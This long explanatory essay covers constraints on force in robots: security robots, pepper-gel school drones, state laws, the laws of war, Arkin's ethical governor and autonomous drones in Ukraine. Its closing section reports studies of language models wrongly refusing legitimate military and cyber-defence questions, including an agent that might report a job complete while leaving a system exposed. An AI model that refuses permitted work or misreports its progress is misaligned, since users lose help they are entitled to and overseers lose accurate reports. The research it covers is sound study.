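Knightscope's service revenue of $8.0 million is roughly what 100 robots would bring in at the New York price. The actual fleet may differ in size, because some of that revenue comes from emergency phones and other customers may pay less per robot. By comparison, the United States has more than a million human guards. Knightscope has also bought Event Risk, a security firm, and now sells human guard services alongside its machines and software, which suggests that many customers want someone who can act on what the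 robot detects.

Even robots that cannot use force have lost contracts. An animal charity in San Francisco gave up its K5 security robot in 2017 after people accused it of using the robot to drive away the homeless. In 2021 New York's police ended their lease of an unarmed robot dog early because of a public outcry over surveillance and militarised policing, though they brought the model back two years later. People objected to what the robots did or might do to the public, and hardly anyone was asking for robots that could use force.

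Police drones that only watch have done far better. Fernández reports in *Called 911?* that police in Chula Vista, California, have flown more than 25,000 drone missions since 2018, with drones arriving in about 97 seconds. New York's drones fly themselves to some emergency calls and stream video to officers' phones. A defence lawyer told Fernández that a drone cannot make an arrest or secure a scene. Officers on the ground still do both, and they decide whether to use force.

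### Dallas and San Francisco

Police have used a robot to kill at least once. In July 2016 a gunman shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiations, police attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and set off the charge, killing him. The police chief, David Brown, approved the plan, and officers controlled the robot throughout.

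Brown said the alternatives would have put his officers in grave danger. The main objection is that an officer facing a gunman may have to shoot at once to survive, but police who send a robot can often wait, or have it deliver tear gas instead of a bomb. In Dallas, though, the gunman claimed to have planted explosives around the city, so waiting was also risky.

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots for deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work. Only a few senior officers could authorise it. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might use them to carry explosives against a violent suspect. Supporters had mass shootings in mind. Opponents expected the police to extend the power to other cases and to use it most in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

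The board reversed itself a week later, after protests. According to The Robot Report, the second vote was unanimous and the ban is temporary. EFF, a digital-rights group, calls San Francisco the first city to ban its police from using deadly force with robots, but argues that other cities should also rule out pepper spray, tasers and rubber bullets. The police could still use their robots to inspect suspected bombs, so the ban took away only a use that would have been rare.

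### Drones for school shootings

Florida and Georgia are now paying for school drones that attack people, although human pilots fly them. Mithril Defense, of Austin, Texas, sells schools a service called Campus Guardian Angel. The drones stay in boxes around the building until a staff member presses a panic button. Pilots in Austin then fly them towards the attacker, using the school's cameras and a digital model of the building. The drones have strobe lights, sirens and pepper gel, and can ram a person at up to 60 mph. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds and stop the attack within a minute.

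The drone weighs 2.5 pounds (The Colorado Sun, 2026). At 60 mph, it would hit with about 250 times the energy that the force limit for factory robots allows in a free impact to the chest. That limit is meant to prevent even minor injuries, so exceeding it doesn't necessarily make the drone lethal. Mithril's chief executive, Justin Marston, told the newspaper that a person it hits would be in extreme pain but "probably" wouldn't die.

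Mithril's own staff can decide to use this force. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reports that the company will ask local police for permission, but won't wait for it in an emergency. Its director of operations told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that staff go straight to ramming or pepper gel if someone is shooting people. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) reports that some pilots are as young as 18. A private employee who has never been inside the school may therefore have a few seconds to decide whether to ram someone.

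Almost every alarm will be false, or about something less serious than a shooting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) cites a count of 435 American school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year. With roughly 100,000 public schools, the nine due to get the drones this year would together expect one shooting in about 690 years, or one in about 70 years if their risk were ten times the average. The pilots' restraint will therefore matter much more often than their speed. The Colorado Sun reports that they rely on police at the school, and on how frantic the person raising the alarm sounds, to spot a false alarm.

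Supporters argue that the drones could save lives in the minutes before police arrive, particularly in schools with no officer on site. They also expose no officer to gunfire. Critics doubt that the drones would work and worry about whom they might hurt:

- Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the attacker.
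- Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, reports that the drones can't get through closed doors. Another consultant told her that when several teachers press their buttons at once, it is hard to locate an attacker before he moves on.
- EFF warns that an attacker might shoot at a drone and hit people running away behind it.
- Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the *Wall Street Journal* that police and others will overuse force once it is easy and carries no risk for them, as DroneXL recounts.

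Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting, so these arguments rest on demonstrations, often against a dummy. Florida plans to measure response times, count violent incidents and ask people whether they feel safer. Its trial can reveal false alarms and injuries, but shootings are so rare that it almost certainly can't show whether the drones stop attackers.

Sales are still small. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students, began using the system in autumn 2026. Police1 reported in October that the system was not yet running in at least five other participating schools, and that the school district in Broward County, Florida, had not authorised pepper spray or any other specific function. Florida and Georgia each set aside about $550,000 for their trials, so the schools there don't pay. One new school in Colorado is paying for the system itself.

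The Texas Tribune's *Photos* puts the running cost at about $8 per student a month. For a school of Deltona's size, that comes to $163,000 a year, enough to pay four full-time guards the median wage. Mithril had demonstrated the drones 25 times by then, about half the time at schools in Texas, but the Texas district testing them had not signed a contract.

In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed a Taser-armed drone for schools. DroneXL reports that nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned and that the company halted development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the board feared that the drone would stun innocent students or that hackers would abuse it.

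Another company hopes to stop a shooter without hurting him. Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?* describes a device from Brecourt Solutions that a drone would carry into contact with the attacker's gun, where it would release tiny magnets to jam the moving parts. This would come closer to satisfying the First Law than pepper gel does, since it protects the victims and is not meant to injure anyone. Brecourt says the device has jammed several types of gun, but the company has published no independent tests, and a moving gun would be much harder for a drone to hit than a person would be.

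### State laws on armed robots

Most state laws and bills on armed robots leave a human in charge of the use of force but differ on which weapons the machine may carry. The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law* lists seven states that had barred police from using armed drones by 2017, and adds that Florida banned weaponised drones later that year. Florida now funds drones with pepper gel, so such a ban may still leave room for less-lethal weapons, which are designed to incapacitate rather than kill. North Dakota's law explicitly exempts these weapons. Its first draft banned all armed police drones, but a lobbyist had the exemption added at the last minute, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts.

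In 2024, both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a broader ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Police Magazine quotes him as explaining that police sometimes use remotely operated robots and less-lethal force to drive armed suspects out of a building. Demand for robots that can hurt people therefore also comes from civilian police. The Illinois General Assembly's *Drone Safety and Interference Prevention Act* (2026), introduced in February, would forbid private operators to arm a drone with any weapon, lethal or not.

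The strictest proposal is the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), which would criminalise making, selling, owning or operating an armed robot, with at least 18 months in custody for a first offence. Its definition of a weapon includes chemical irritants, so Mithril could not sell its pepper-gel drones there. The bill would also forbid anyone, including police, from using a robot to restrain a person. Police could still use armed robots against explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in danger, but the bill has no exception for using one to attack a person, as police did in Dallas. It exempts the armed forces and their contractors.

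The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and it was awaiting action in the Senate in July 2026, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). Boston Dynamics, a Massachusetts robot maker that has pledged not to arm its machines, supported an earlier version because it expected the law to "bring stability to an emerging market" and thought the ban on weapons would help it sell robots.

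### How the lack of force affects sales

Police have adopted surveillance drones far more widely than attack drones, which fits Boston Dynamics' view. Even an unarmed robot dog caused enough alarm to lose a contract, and a weapon would presumably have caused more. When Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* asked readers about the school drones, one supported using them to gather information but not to attack. A few Facebook comments are weak evidence, but public suspicion clearly can cost a supplier sales.

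The comparison is uneven, however, because a camera drone is useful on thousands of calls a year, while few schools will ever need to stop a gunman. Camera drones would probably sell better than armed ones even if nobody objected to weapons. It is also hard to judge the effect of a harm-avoidance constraint from guard robots, because Knightscope's customers never had the choice of a robot that could use force. To offer one, the company would need to invent a machine that could hold a struggling person without injuring him, and would face lawsuits when it failed. The lack of force probably limits how many guards a K5 can replace, but it doesn't explain why the company loses money on the work its robots already do.

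Mithril could test the effect by offering similar schools the same drones at the same price, some with only lights, sirens and cameras and some with gel and ramming as well. If more schools bought the drones without gel and ramming, the limit would be helping sales. Broward County's decision on pepper spray will provide a little evidence of this kind. If the Massachusetts bill becomes law, researchers could also compare purchases of unarmed robots there with those in similar states, before and after it takes effect. An increase relative to the other states would support Boston Dynamics' position, while a decrease would suggest that police had wanted the option of force.

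## Military robots and the laws of war

Armed forces have no use for a weapon under a strict constraint, as Singer argued, but they have long sent soldiers to war under a conditional one, the laws of war. Governments generally accept that these laws cover machines too. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the British defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, including with weapons that detect, select and engage targets.

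A minister risks little by saying this. The constraint affects adoption only when it stops a weapon from firing at a target its owner wants to hit.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

A News lists the three main duties of an attacker under the laws of war. These laws already apply to autonomous weapons, although treaty talks have produced no special rules for them.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. A machine-gunner may fire at soldiers crossing a field but not at the farmer who owns it. He must also stop firing at a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands, or who is too badly wounded to fight, even though that soldier is still in uniform.

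Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target will probably hurt civilians as well. The expected harm to them must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, though the law provides no formula for weighing the two. A commander might lawfully blow up a large ammunition depot knowing that the blast could kill a night watchman, but not flatten a block of flats to kill one lookout on the roof.

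An attacker must take feasible precautions to check the target and reduce the harm. In February 2026 the United States struck a girls' school in Iran after mistaking it for a military target, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. The school stood beside a naval base in Minab, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that about 120 children were killed. Planners could have compared the building with recent photographs, or struck at night, when the classrooms would have been empty. They had used an AI targeting system, but the United States has not released its findings, so it is unclear whether the software contributed to the mistake.

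### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to turn these duties into software with funding from the US Army. He, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described the result in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It works roughly like this:

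1. It collects evidence about the target: what it is, how certain the identification is, where it is and what stands nearby. If the identification is too uncertain, the robot holds fire.
2. It checks the attack against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are an army's own orders about when to use force. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation to fire, meaning an order that positively requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one the robot holds fire, even if the attack would be lawful.
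4. It searches the available weapons, aim points and firing positions for the combination that is likely enough to destroy the target and does the least collateral damage. If every combination would do too much damage for a target of that importance, the robot holds fire.

A human operator can override the governor by stopping a permitted attack or ordering a forbidden one. Before ordering a forbidden attack, the operator must learn which rule it breaks and then accept responsibility for it.

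In Arkin's best-known test, his team recreated a real decision in a simulator. In July 2006 an American drone photographed about 190 Taliban fighters standing in rows in Afghanistan, apparently at a funeral. The Americans did not attack, because the group was in a cemetery. The simulated aircraft identified the group as Taliban with enough certainty to pass the first step, but a prohibition on firing into cemeteries blocked the attack at the second. The test ended before the governor reached the choice of weapon, so whether a small missile might have spared the graves was irrelevant. If the fighters had moved to an open road, the prohibition would no longer have applied, and an order to attack Taliban in the area would have sent the governor on to the fourth step.

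The Americans gave up an attractive target to follow their own prohibition, which was stricter than the laws of war. Under those laws, a cemetery can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes.

In a hypothetical example of the fourth step, two enemy trucks stop near a farmhouse. The commander requires an 80% chance of destroying them and accepts no more than one expected civilian death.

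| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb between the trucks | 97% | 3.0 | Rejected, too much harm |
| Missile at the truck nearer the house | 88% | 0.6 | Allowed |
| Missile at the truck farther from the house | 84% | 0.1 | Selected |
| Cannon | 45% | 0.05 | Rejected, too likely to fail |

The governor reduces effectiveness by 4 points and expected deaths from 0.6 to 0.1, a trade-off most officers would probably accept. But people had to set both limits, and the result also depended on an estimate of the expected deaths.

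Arkin ran all his tests in simulation, and the simulator supplied the governor with facts about the targets. The tests show that software can apply such rules when it is given this information, but not that a robot could gather it on a battlefield. No armed force is known to have fielded an ethical governor.

### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

Arkin's goal was a robot that breaks the laws of war less often than soldiers do, and he did not claim that it would never kill the wrong person. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) adopt the same goal in *Robots in War*, a paper sponsored by the US Navy. They call this a low standard and cite a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines thought that non-combatants deserved respect and dignity, well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade, and about 10% said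 they had mistreated a non-combatant unnecessarily.

A robot feels no anger when a soldier in its unit is killed. It also has no life of its own to protect, so it can wait until someone shoots at it, while a frightened soldier may fire first at a man reaching into his coat. Lin and colleagues add that robots could report soldiers' abuses, which might prevent some of them, but also worry that this could weaken a squad's cohesion.

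Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objected that robots cannot meet the requirement of distinction, which is to tell civilians from fighters. The laws of war define a civilian as anyone who is not a fighter, so programmers have no description of a civilian that software could match. People work out who is fighting from behaviour and context, and Sharkey saw no prospect of robots doing so reliably.

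Even a fairly accurate target-recognition system could select many civilians in a town. Suppose it identifies 95% of fighters correctly and mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters. In a neighbourhood with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, it would mark 19 fighters and about 20 civilians as targets, so more than half would be people it must not attack. Along a trench with 200 soldiers and 2 civilians, it would mark 190 soldiers and almost certainly no civilians.

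Arkin replied that armies should use such robots only in narrow situations, ideally where few civilians are present, and have them hold fire when in doubt. The trench example supports him, but an army that follows this rule gets less use from the robots it buys, since much recent fighting has taken place in towns. The absence of civilians also does not help a robot recognize when soldiers in a trench are surrendering. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks* reports the Red Cross's worry that autonomous weapons cannot tell wounded or surrendering soldiers from active ones.

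Sharkey's other main objection was that no computer can calculate proportionality, because nobody has a way to measure a child's life against a bridge. Arkin's design avoids this by having people decide before the mission how much harm each target justifies. This works for a bridge, whose importance changes slowly, but less well for a truck that was carrying shells when the robot took off and is carrying refugees when it arrives.

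In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asked who would be responsible if a truly autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who might have warned the army that the machine could act in ways they did not foresee, or the commander, who did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody be answerable for each death. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who also act with some independence but cannot carry full responsibility.

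One answer is that a commander who releases a weapon knowing its error rate is responsible for its errors, as an artillery officer is for shells that fall short. Arkin wanted the robot to record who had accepted responsibility for each mission. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued in June 2026, also makes commanders at every level personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). These measures establish who is to blame, but Sparrow could still object that the blame is unfair if nobody could have predicted the robot's decision. An officer who expects to be blamed also has good reason to refuse an unpredictable weapon.

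The debate has mostly lacked figures on robots' mistakes. The survey in Iraq shows that soldiers often fall short, but a robot that feels no anger could still kill more civilians because it sees poorly. Evidence of human error also does not persuade every soldier to trust a machine. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger uses a mistaken shooting in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment.

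### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the meaning of "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation. Human judgment can consist of deciding where, when, how and why to use the weapon, so nobody has to approve each shot.

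The directive also requires realistic testing. Writing to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Gallego (2026) describes it as ensuring that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and can be stopped. A drone that searches one stretch of the front for half an hour and then shuts down could satisfy the directive without anyone choosing its individual targets.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised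 defences against missile attacks on bases and ships, and weapons that attack only targets a person has selected.

The directive does not ban any weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters this and called it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers of autonomous weapons. It is also unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. By 2019 no weapon had needed a review, according to Breaking Defense, and in 2023 the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any had gone through one. The review may have discouraged developers from proposing weapons that would need it, or there may have been few such weapons to review.

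NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline passed on 3 September, but Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the rule on 16 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced it since. Gallego feared that a quick revision would shorten testing and put American troops and their allies at risk. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force.

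Other Pentagon documents point towards less human control. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV describes a targeting manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that fast-moving wars may require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but contains none. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

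Pentagon staff don't always follow the department's guidelines for AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO asked officials on ten military AI projects about six principles from 2021. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. The office that helps to teach staff the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

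### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Jamming is the most immediate pressure on militaries to reduce human control. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets. If a rule required a person to confirm each attack at the last moment, a drone that lost its link could not attack.

Armies have found several ways round this, and they leave people with very different amounts of control. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes most of them:

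| System | What people decide | What software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drone on a fibre-optic cable | The target, with control until impact | Little or nothing |
| Drone with "last-mile" target lock | The target | Steering in the final seconds |
| Russian drones sent to Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The area and the kinds of object to attack | Which object to hit |
| Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut, 2024 | The area and the time | Which targets to hit |

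Both armies now use last-mile lock routinely. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called the TFL-1 that adds it to other makers' drones. The company claims the module starts at $150 and increases the hit rate two to five times. If a $1,000 drone hits its target 20% of the time, each hit costs $5,000. If adding the module only doubles the hit rate, each hit costs $1,150 / 0.4, or $2,875. So if the company's lower figure is right, an army that refused this much autonomy would pay over 70% more for each hit.

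The person still chooses the target, and Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human decides to use the technology. Fibre-optic drones cannot be jammed. Jamming therefore explains why armies want drones that can finish an attack alone, but it does not force them to let drones choose targets. Full autonomy also lets operators send a drone to search an area without knowing what is there, and without a radio signal that could reveal their position.

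Russian operators apparently let drones choose their own targets on 6 July 2026, when they sent about six towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km behind the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. One probably chose the station's propane tanks, missed, and exploded against a block of flats near people sheltering there. Three civilians died. Investigators reconstructed the attack from an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, a type that sells from $249, which still held the drone's maps and the code for what it should attack.

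A human pilot could also have missed the tanks, but might have seen the people and turned away. The drone had a list of things to hit, but nothing in the wreckage or the published accounts suggests that it had a list of things to avoid or any other equivalent of Arkin's second step.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such an attack may be lawful if only enemy fighters are in the area, but the drones would have to recognise anyone who tried to surrender. In 2023, by contrast, a Ukrainian drone crew near Bakhmut saw a Russian soldier signal his surrender and used the drone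 to lead him to their lines.

Fully autonomous attacks still seem to be rare compared with the enormous number of piloted ones. They may be undercounted, though, because a drone with target lock can look identical to one that picks its own target, and investigators cannot always recover the software.

### Speed, numbers and enemies who exploit the rules

A person can also have formal control of a weapon without having time to exercise that control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September 2026 that AI has cut some targeting decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes and that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported.

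Human approval becomes harder as each operator controls more drones. In January Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, though nobody has verified the demonstration. If 200 drones each found a target and the soldier took 20 seconds to check each one, the last drone would wait about 67 minutes for approval. If he had to approve them all within a minute, he would have 0.3 seconds for each. An army can hire more operators or send fewer drones, but letting the drones decide avoids both the extra expense and the smaller force.

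The United States is now moving towards these numbers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says it has about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million this year. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new military command for drones and robots should start work by October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines. Michael also insists on appropriate human judgment "at every level". The command can do both if people choose targets in advance, but not if someone has to examine each target as it appears.

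An enemy can also exploit a constraint. Fighters who know that a drone will not fire within 50 m of a school can park their rocket launcher within that distance. Others may raise their hands, wait for the robot to stop and then shoot. Feigning surrender in this way is a war crime, and so is using civilians as shields, but the side using the robot must still spare civilians and people who genuinely surrender. Pedestrians can exploit a cautious self-driving car in much the same way.

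Human soldiers face these tricks too, so obeying the law puts an army at no extra disadvantage when a robot does it as well as they would. The disadvantage might even be smaller, because a soldier who waits to see whether a surrender is genuine risks his life, while a drone that waits risks about $1,000. But robots add a disadvantage by being predictable, since an enemy who has learned a drone's exact limit can exploit it on every drone of that type until someone updates the software. An army would therefore want to keep the limits secret and change them often, which makes it harder for outsiders to check that they exist.

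### Friendly fire, liability and trust

Armies also have reason to want constraints because malfunctioning robots can kill their own soldiers. In October 2007, a partly automated South African cannon malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14. Lin and colleagues also describe reports from 2008 that SWORDS, an American robot with a machine gun, had pointed its weapon at friendly soldiers in Iraq without a command. According to later reports, this did not happen, but the robot had malfunctioned before it was deployed. Commanders are unlikely to deploy a robot with that reputation alongside their troops.

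Directive 3000.09 began largely as a safeguard against such failures. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the 2012 version was meant to reduce the chance of "unintended engagements" from causes such as human error, faulty software and enemy hacking. "Unintended" here means not intended by the army using the weapon, so the rule protects friendly soldiers as much as civilians.

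An officer who is personally accountable for a robot's attacks will also want a record of what it detected and why it fired. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told Congress at the September hearing that this information can be hard to reconstruct with complex AI systems, and urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. Arkin's governor would help, because an investigator could see which prohibitions had applied.

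These motives give armies more reason to adopt some constraints than others. An army loses its own people and equipment when a robot fires on its own side, but enemy civilians bear most of the harm from a disproportionate attack. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and money and that its senior committee had stopped meeting. One would expect this if armies value constraints mainly for their own protection, although the targeting manual from April gave more space to civilian harm than its predecessor.

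### What officers, cadets and the public think

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters ask about them in general. Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults in 28 countries in 2020 and 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found 61% opposed and 21% in favour. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and found 55% opposed and 26% in favour.

Support for autonomous weapons in polls depends heavily on how the question is worded. Horowitz ran two survey experiments in the United States for a 2016 paper, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*. Support rose significantly when participants read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. General polls may therefore overstate how much resistance a government would meet during an arms race or a war.

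People with military experience also tend to prefer human control. Arkin and Lilia Moshkina surveyed 430 people in 2007, including soldiers, policymakers and robotics researchers. Respondents found lethal force most acceptable from a soldier, less acceptable from a robot acting for a soldier, and least acceptable from a robot that decided for itself. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed several hundred trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees valued robots for keeping troops out of danger, but were less willing to serve beside robots that had less human oversight.

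Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed senior American officers at two war colleges in 2023 and found that they could support using AI-enabled weapons without trusting them, which he called a trust paradox. Their support may reflect a belief that the United States has to keep up with its rivals, which would fit Horowitz's results. Because officers can support weapons they don't trust, an army's decision to buy a weapon is poor evidence that its officers are happy with the weapon's limits.

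## Language models that refuse military questions

When Arkin's ethical governor blocks an attack, the operator can find out which rule the attack would break. A language model trained to avoid harm usually has no explicit list of rules. Its developers reward it during training for declining harmful requests, and it then declines new requests that resemble them. Military requests often do, so the model may wrongly refuse a soldier's lawful question.

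Armed forces are building these models into their command systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for combat, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence.

Some military robots may depend on language models too. The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work* mentions a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. If a language model interprets the orders, the drones will not carry out any order the model refuses. A drone that wrongly holds fire may do little damage, but a supply robot that refuses to carry ammunition could leave its own side defenceless.

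### What triggers a refusal

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes evasive answers and vague advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

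The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups contained different requests, so those with attack vocabulary may also have asked for more sensitive help. The figures also imply that only about 5% of requests contained these words and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them, so a list of forbidden words would explain few of the refusals.

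Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given one refused and one answered request, a classifier that used only attack words and claims of authorisation would pick out the refused one 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole request would do so 83% of the time. The models apparently respond to a request's general similarity to harmful ones, which is harder for a user to predict or avoid than a banned word.

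Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the requests to remove these phrases, refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make them. An army would tell a model that its users were soldiers, and this could make the model less useful.

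A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but a software agent working alone may be unable to do either. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could leave a computer exposed while reporting the job complete. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system's defences. If refusals were independent, an agent that had to do both tasks would avoid a refusal on both 37% of the time (0.657 × 0.562).

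### Questions written by veterans

EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells military language models, tested whether models refuse soldiers' questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions for the test without help from AI (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*). The main writer had spent 20 years in the special forces. The questions had to be realistic and common, but the company also chose them because models were likely to refuse them.

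The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three of their own. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another language model classified the response as a refusal, a deflection or a statement that the model lacked the information. Blank responses formed a separate category. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
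|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

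Grok 4.1 Fast answered far fewer questions when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped robot models respect physical limits in the ASIMOV-2.0 tests, so a developer who turns on reasoning to make a military robot safer may also get more refusals.

The choice of questions also changed the results. FitzGerald and colleagues had a language model write another 1,047 military questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6% of the veterans' questions but only 11.7% of the new ones, while Command R+, a model from Cohere, rose from 17.5% to 56.7%. A buyer who chose a model based on one set of questions could find that it answers fewer when soldiers ask different ones.

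EdgeRunner has a commercial reason to show that ordinary models refuse too much, but it also reported that one of its own three military models refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions. The larger problem is that questions were chosen to provoke refusals, so a 95% refusal rate on them doesn't mean that a model would refuse 95% of a soldier's questions.

### A quiz on military doctrine

Another test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found almost no refusals. It gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the laws of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question asks what limits a planned attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer combines the duties of proportionality and precautions.

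No model refused more than nine of the quiz questions (1.7%), and leading models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none. GPT-5 Mini answered every quiz question but refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest refusal rate on the quiz, at 1.3%, although it answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model.

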